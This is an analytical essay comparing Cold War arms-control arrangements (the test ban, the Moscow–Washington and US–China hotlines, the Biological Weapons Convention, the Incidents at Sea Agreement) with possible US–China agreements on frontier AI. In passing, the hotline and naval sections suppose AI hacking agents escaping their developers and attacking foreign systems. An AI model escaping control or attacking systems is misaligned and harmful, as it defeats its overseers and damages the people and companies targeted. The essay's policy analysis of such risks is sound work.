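The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 and opened talks in Geneva. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), experts from both sides of the Cold War had just concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. But instruments could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors, whom the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, regarded as spies.

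The dispute came down to how many inspections to allow each year. In 1960 the United States suggested 20 and the Soviet Union offered three, according to a chronology in Time. Khrushchev withdrew the offer in 1961 and renewed it in December 1962, and the Americans came down to seven. Part of the remaining gap was due to a misunderstanding. The American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had talked informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister without an interpreter. Dean remembered mentioning eight to ten inspections, but the Soviets said he had offered two to four, according to the *Summary of Print Volume VII* from the US State Department's Office of the Historian.

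Macmillan tried to close the gap. In his *Letter from Macmillan to President Kennedy, March 16*, he assumed that about 25 unexplained tremors a year would occur in the Soviet Union. He estimated that the West would have nearly a one in four chance of catching a secret test with seven inspections, and a one in nine chance with three. A series of tests would be easier to catch. If three of the 25 tremors were bombs and inspectors chose sites at random, they would find at least one bomb about 65% of the time with seven inspections, and about 33% of the time with three.

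Macmillan suggested about five inspections a year, with unused visits carried over to the next year, and proposed sending Khrushchev an emissary, perhaps Averell Harriman. Kennedy did not want to agree a number at a summit before settling how inspections would work. He suggested a joint letter instead in his *Message From President Kennedy to Prime Minister Macmillan*. The Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963) shows that they wrote to Khrushchev on 15 April and offered to send senior representatives to Moscow. Khrushchev accepted, and Kennedy sent Harriman.

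Macmillan had some leverage over Kennedy. In 1962 the Americans wanted to use Christmas Island, a remote British territory in the Pacific, for atmospheric nuclear tests. Macmillan agreed, but asked Kennedy to combine the announcement with a new disarmament proposal. British scientists also worked on detecting tests, according to Moore's *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*. And Britain had its own nuclear weapons, so a test ban needed its signature.

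Britain contributed much less to the final talks. Duncan Wilson, a Foreign Office official, told an American friend that the British envoy, Lord Hailsham, had arrived in Moscow with barely two hours of briefing and that Harriman had dominated the discussions. *Memorandum from Barnett to Sullivan, July 30* records the conversation. Wilson may have spoken out of a grudge against Hailsham, but he had little reason to flatter the Americans by belittling his own delegation.

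Macmillan helped start the talks that led to the treaty, though Kennedy and Khrushchev decided its terms. Burnham could similarly propose drafts and meetings, but he has less to bargain with, because AISI needs American permission to test the best American models, whereas in 1962 Washington needed Christmas Island.

### How the negotiators avoided the inspection problem

Kennedy and Macmillan had proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in September 1961, and in August 1962 their governments drafted a treaty covering the atmosphere, outer space and the sea. Other countries could detect such tests from a distance, so the ban did not need inspections. Khrushchev rejected this approach until July 1963, when he withdrew his offer of inspections and accepted a ban of this kind. The negotiators finished the text in ten days.

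The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout. None of its three original parties is known to have tested in the atmosphere again, but they continued to test underground for decades. Kennedy had promised his military chiefs an energetic underground programme in return for their support. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) adds that the treaty weakened public pressure for a complete ban because it removed the most visible part of the arms race. Diplomats did not complete a comprehensive treaty until 1996, and it is still not in force.

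Governments could similarly limit only the AI training runs that satellites can find. But training a model of a given ability becomes easier to hide each year, which was not true of underground tests. Governments also owned every nuclear bomb, so Kennedy could stop American tests by giving an order, whereas private companies develop frontier AI and anyone can copy an open-weight model.

An AI agreement could also have the side effect that Kimball and Boese describe. If incident reporting made AI accidents less alarming, voters might stop asking for limits on the research that causes them.

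### Why China stayed outside

China was still building its first bomb in 1963, so a ban on atmospheric testing would have hindered it more than the countries that had already tested hundreds of weapons. China also had reason to think the treaty was aimed at it. Burr and Montford write that Kennedy's advisers hoped to isolate Beijing, and that Kennedy told Harriman to sound out Khrushchev about joint action against the Chinese nuclear programme. Khrushchev did not respond to the hints.

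Six days after negotiators finished the test ban treaty, China called instead for the destruction of all nuclear weapons and a conference of heads of government, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*. On 16 October 1964, the day of its first nuclear test, China called the treaty "a big fraud" that protected the three powers' monopoly, in a statement published by the Wilson Center (1964). France also refused to sign. It tested in the atmosphere until 1974, and China until 1980.

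China's argument in 1963 resembles its present complaint about "exclusive groups" and technological monopolies. If China joined the United States and Britain in freezing frontier AI, other countries might make the same objection to all three.

### Hotlines and who answers them

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the Moscow–Washington hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. The line carried written messages by teleprinter, which gave each side time to translate and think. *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* quotes the American position that the line should be kept for emergencies. The first substantive message came on 5 June 1967, at the start of the Six-Day War between Israel and its neighbours. The two leaders had exchanged 20 messages by 10 June, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*.

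Historians rate the hotline less highly than the leaders did. In *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, Simon and Simon call it a poor channel for negotiating in a crisis and argue that it works less well when ordinary diplomacy cannot keep up with it. The two governments still used it in serious crises.

Washington and Beijing set up a presidential line in 1998 and a defence telephone link in 2008. Under the 2008 agreement, one side requests a call and the other has 48 hours or more to respond, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023). The table draws mainly on that article and on Freeman and McFarland's *Seatbelts for Speeders* (2026). It also includes attempts to make contact through other channels, some from before the formal lines existed.

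| Date | Event | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | US aircraft bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake | President Jiang Zemin refuses President Clinton's call for several days |
| April 2001 | An American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collide | Chinese officials do not respond for 12 or 24 hours; accounts differ |
| March 2009 | Chinese vessels surround an American surveillance ship | The phone rings unanswered; officials talk about 24 hours later |
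| 2016 | A Chinese ship seizes an American underwater drone | Neither side seems to use the defence link |
| Autumn 2020 | China fears an American attack before the US election | General Mark Milley gets through and reassures his counterpart |
| August 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the US House, visits Taiwan | Milley and the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, cannot reach their counterparts |
| February 2023 | A US fighter shoots down a Chinese balloon | China refuses Austin's call |

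The longer estimate for 2001 comes from Pacific Forum (2022), an American research institute. The equipment had worked, but China had chosen not to take the call. In 2023 a Chinese defence ministry spokesman said that the shooting had "failed to create a proper atmosphere" for talks, according to The Washington Times (2023).

Freeman and McFarland offer several explanations for the unanswered calls. Chinese officers cannot speak for their government until the leadership has agreed on a position, which may take days. Many Chinese leaders also suspect that hotlines encourage the United States to take risks near China's coast, because a phone call can limit the consequences. Most accounts of unanswered calls come from American officials, but China has publicly confirmed the 2023 refusal.

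The AI incident channel could have the same problem. David Sedney, who negotiated the 2008 link, told Fortune that Chinese staff answered test calls and thanked the Americans for holiday greetings, but that nothing happened when the Americans raised anything sensitive. Successful test calls would be weak evidence that the AI channel would work in an emergency. A 48-hour wait would also be too long, since the attack on Hugging Face took only about two days.

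The 2020 call is more encouraging than the 2023 one. Milley called to explain what his own side was doing, and China wanted to know. A government warning that one of its own companies' AI agents had escaped would be making a similar call. In 2023, Austin called about a Chinese balloon that the United States had shot down, and China declined the call. A government that calls to complain about another country's agent may get the same response.

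Freeman and McFarland also discuss a proposal for a text channel that lets each side acknowledge a message without replying to it. This would suit AI incidents, because a junior official could confirm receipt of a list of compromised addresses without speaking for Xi. The biggest difference from the military links is that the people who know the facts would work for a company.

### A ban without inspectors

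The Biological Weapons Convention, which grew out of a British draft of 1969, opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. Members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can consult that member or complain to the UN Security Council, where China, the United States, Britain, France and Russia each have a veto.

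The Soviet Union helped write the convention and broke it from the start. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that worked on weapons, and the wider programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but the American biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues later mapped the victims and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the site.

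Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. Russia then agreed with Britain and the United States to allow visits, but the arrangement collapsed within a few years, before Western inspectors had seen the main military laboratories.

Later attempts to add checks failed. Members negotiated a verification protocol from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected it. American officials said it would not catch cheats and could expose commercial and defence secrets. AI companies could say the same about inspections of their models. In 2022 Russia asked the Security Council to investigate its claims about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine. China voted with Russia, and Britain, France and the United States voted against.

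The convention still achieved something. More than 180 countries have joined, including China in 1984, and no government openly claims a right to biological weapons. Britain and the United States made the ban part of their criminal law. Pasechnik's evidence also showed that the Soviet Union had broken a promise, which made it easier for London and Washington to confront Moscow. But the convention did not end the American programme, because President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969. He gave up little, since the United States had nuclear weapons and his advisers doubted that germs would be useful in war.

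In AI, as in biology, the same equipment and knowledge can serve good or bad purposes. A laboratory can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and a model that finds software flaws can help a defender or an attacker. If governments adopted the scientists' red lines without a way to check compliance, they would be making a similar promise. It would be harder to keep, because governments expect frontier AI to bring great wealth and power.

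### Rules for ships

American and Soviet warships spent much of the 1960s following and obstructing each other. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* scraped against Soviet ships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. The two navies negotiated the Incidents at Sea Agreement to stop a collision from starting a fight, and signed it in Moscow in May 1972.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union required captains to keep clear of each other's formations, use agreed signals before manoeuvring, and not simulate attacks by pointing guns or missiles at the other side. The two navies reported problems through naval attachés, and their officers met every year to review the incidents. The agreement did not limit how many ships each side could have or where they could sail.

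The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union was tested in October 1973, when large American and Soviet fleets watched each other in the eastern Mediterranean during an Arab–Israeli war. There was no serious accident. The agreement did not prevent every confrontation, however. In 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped American warships in the Black Sea because Moscow disputed their right to sail through Soviet territorial waters. Britain had signed its own version of the agreement with the Soviet Union in 1986.

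The US–China arrangements have a weaker record. A 1998 agreement set up regular meetings on maritime safety but contained no detailed rules for ships or aircraft. The collision over the South China Sea came three years later. In 2014 the two governments added non-binding rules of behaviour and extended them to aircraft in 2015. China suspended the meetings after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and resumed them in 2024. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. China blames such encounters on American surveillance near its coast.

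Geography helps to explain the difference. American and Soviet ships followed each other around the world, so each navy expected to benefit from the rules. American forces operate near China far more often than Chinese forces operate near the United States, so Beijing may see rules that make those operations safer as legitimising them.

Escaped agents from either country could harm AI companies in the other, which is closer to the Soviet case. The two governments could agree that developers must not test hacking agents on live foreign systems and must stop an agent when warned. The main obstacle is identification. A warship flies a flag and has a captain, but the victim of an AI agent may not know who launched it, and someone else may have copied the model. The rules would also need revising more often than naval signals do, so an annual meeting of specialists, like the one the navies held,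 might not be enough.

### Which agreements rivals have kept

Rivals kept the test ban and, for the most part, the Soviet naval agreement. Each side could quickly detect a breach without entering the other's country, and could respond in kind by resuming tests or harassing ships. Neither agreement required a government to give up something it considered essential. By contrast, the Soviet Union was able to violate the Biological Weapons Convention for nearly two decades because it could hide the work. American officers also had no way to make Beijing answer their phone calls.

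On that reading, governments are most likely to keep rules about conduct that their rivals can observe, such as a ban on testing agents against foreign networks. A promise to limit research inside a laboratory would be harder for rivals to observe, as with the biological weapons ban. The incident channel depends more on whether both governments want the information at that moment than on how well they draft the text.

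These cases cannot show how often rivals keep their agreements. They are famous partly because they led to treaties or scandals, and many failed negotiations left nothing to study. Most also come from the Cold War, when two governments controlled the dangerous technology themselves. The Soviet and Chinese naval arrangements are the fairest comparison, since the American navy took part in both, but the Chinese arrangements also had weaker rules, which makes it hard to tell whether the rules or the rival mattered more.
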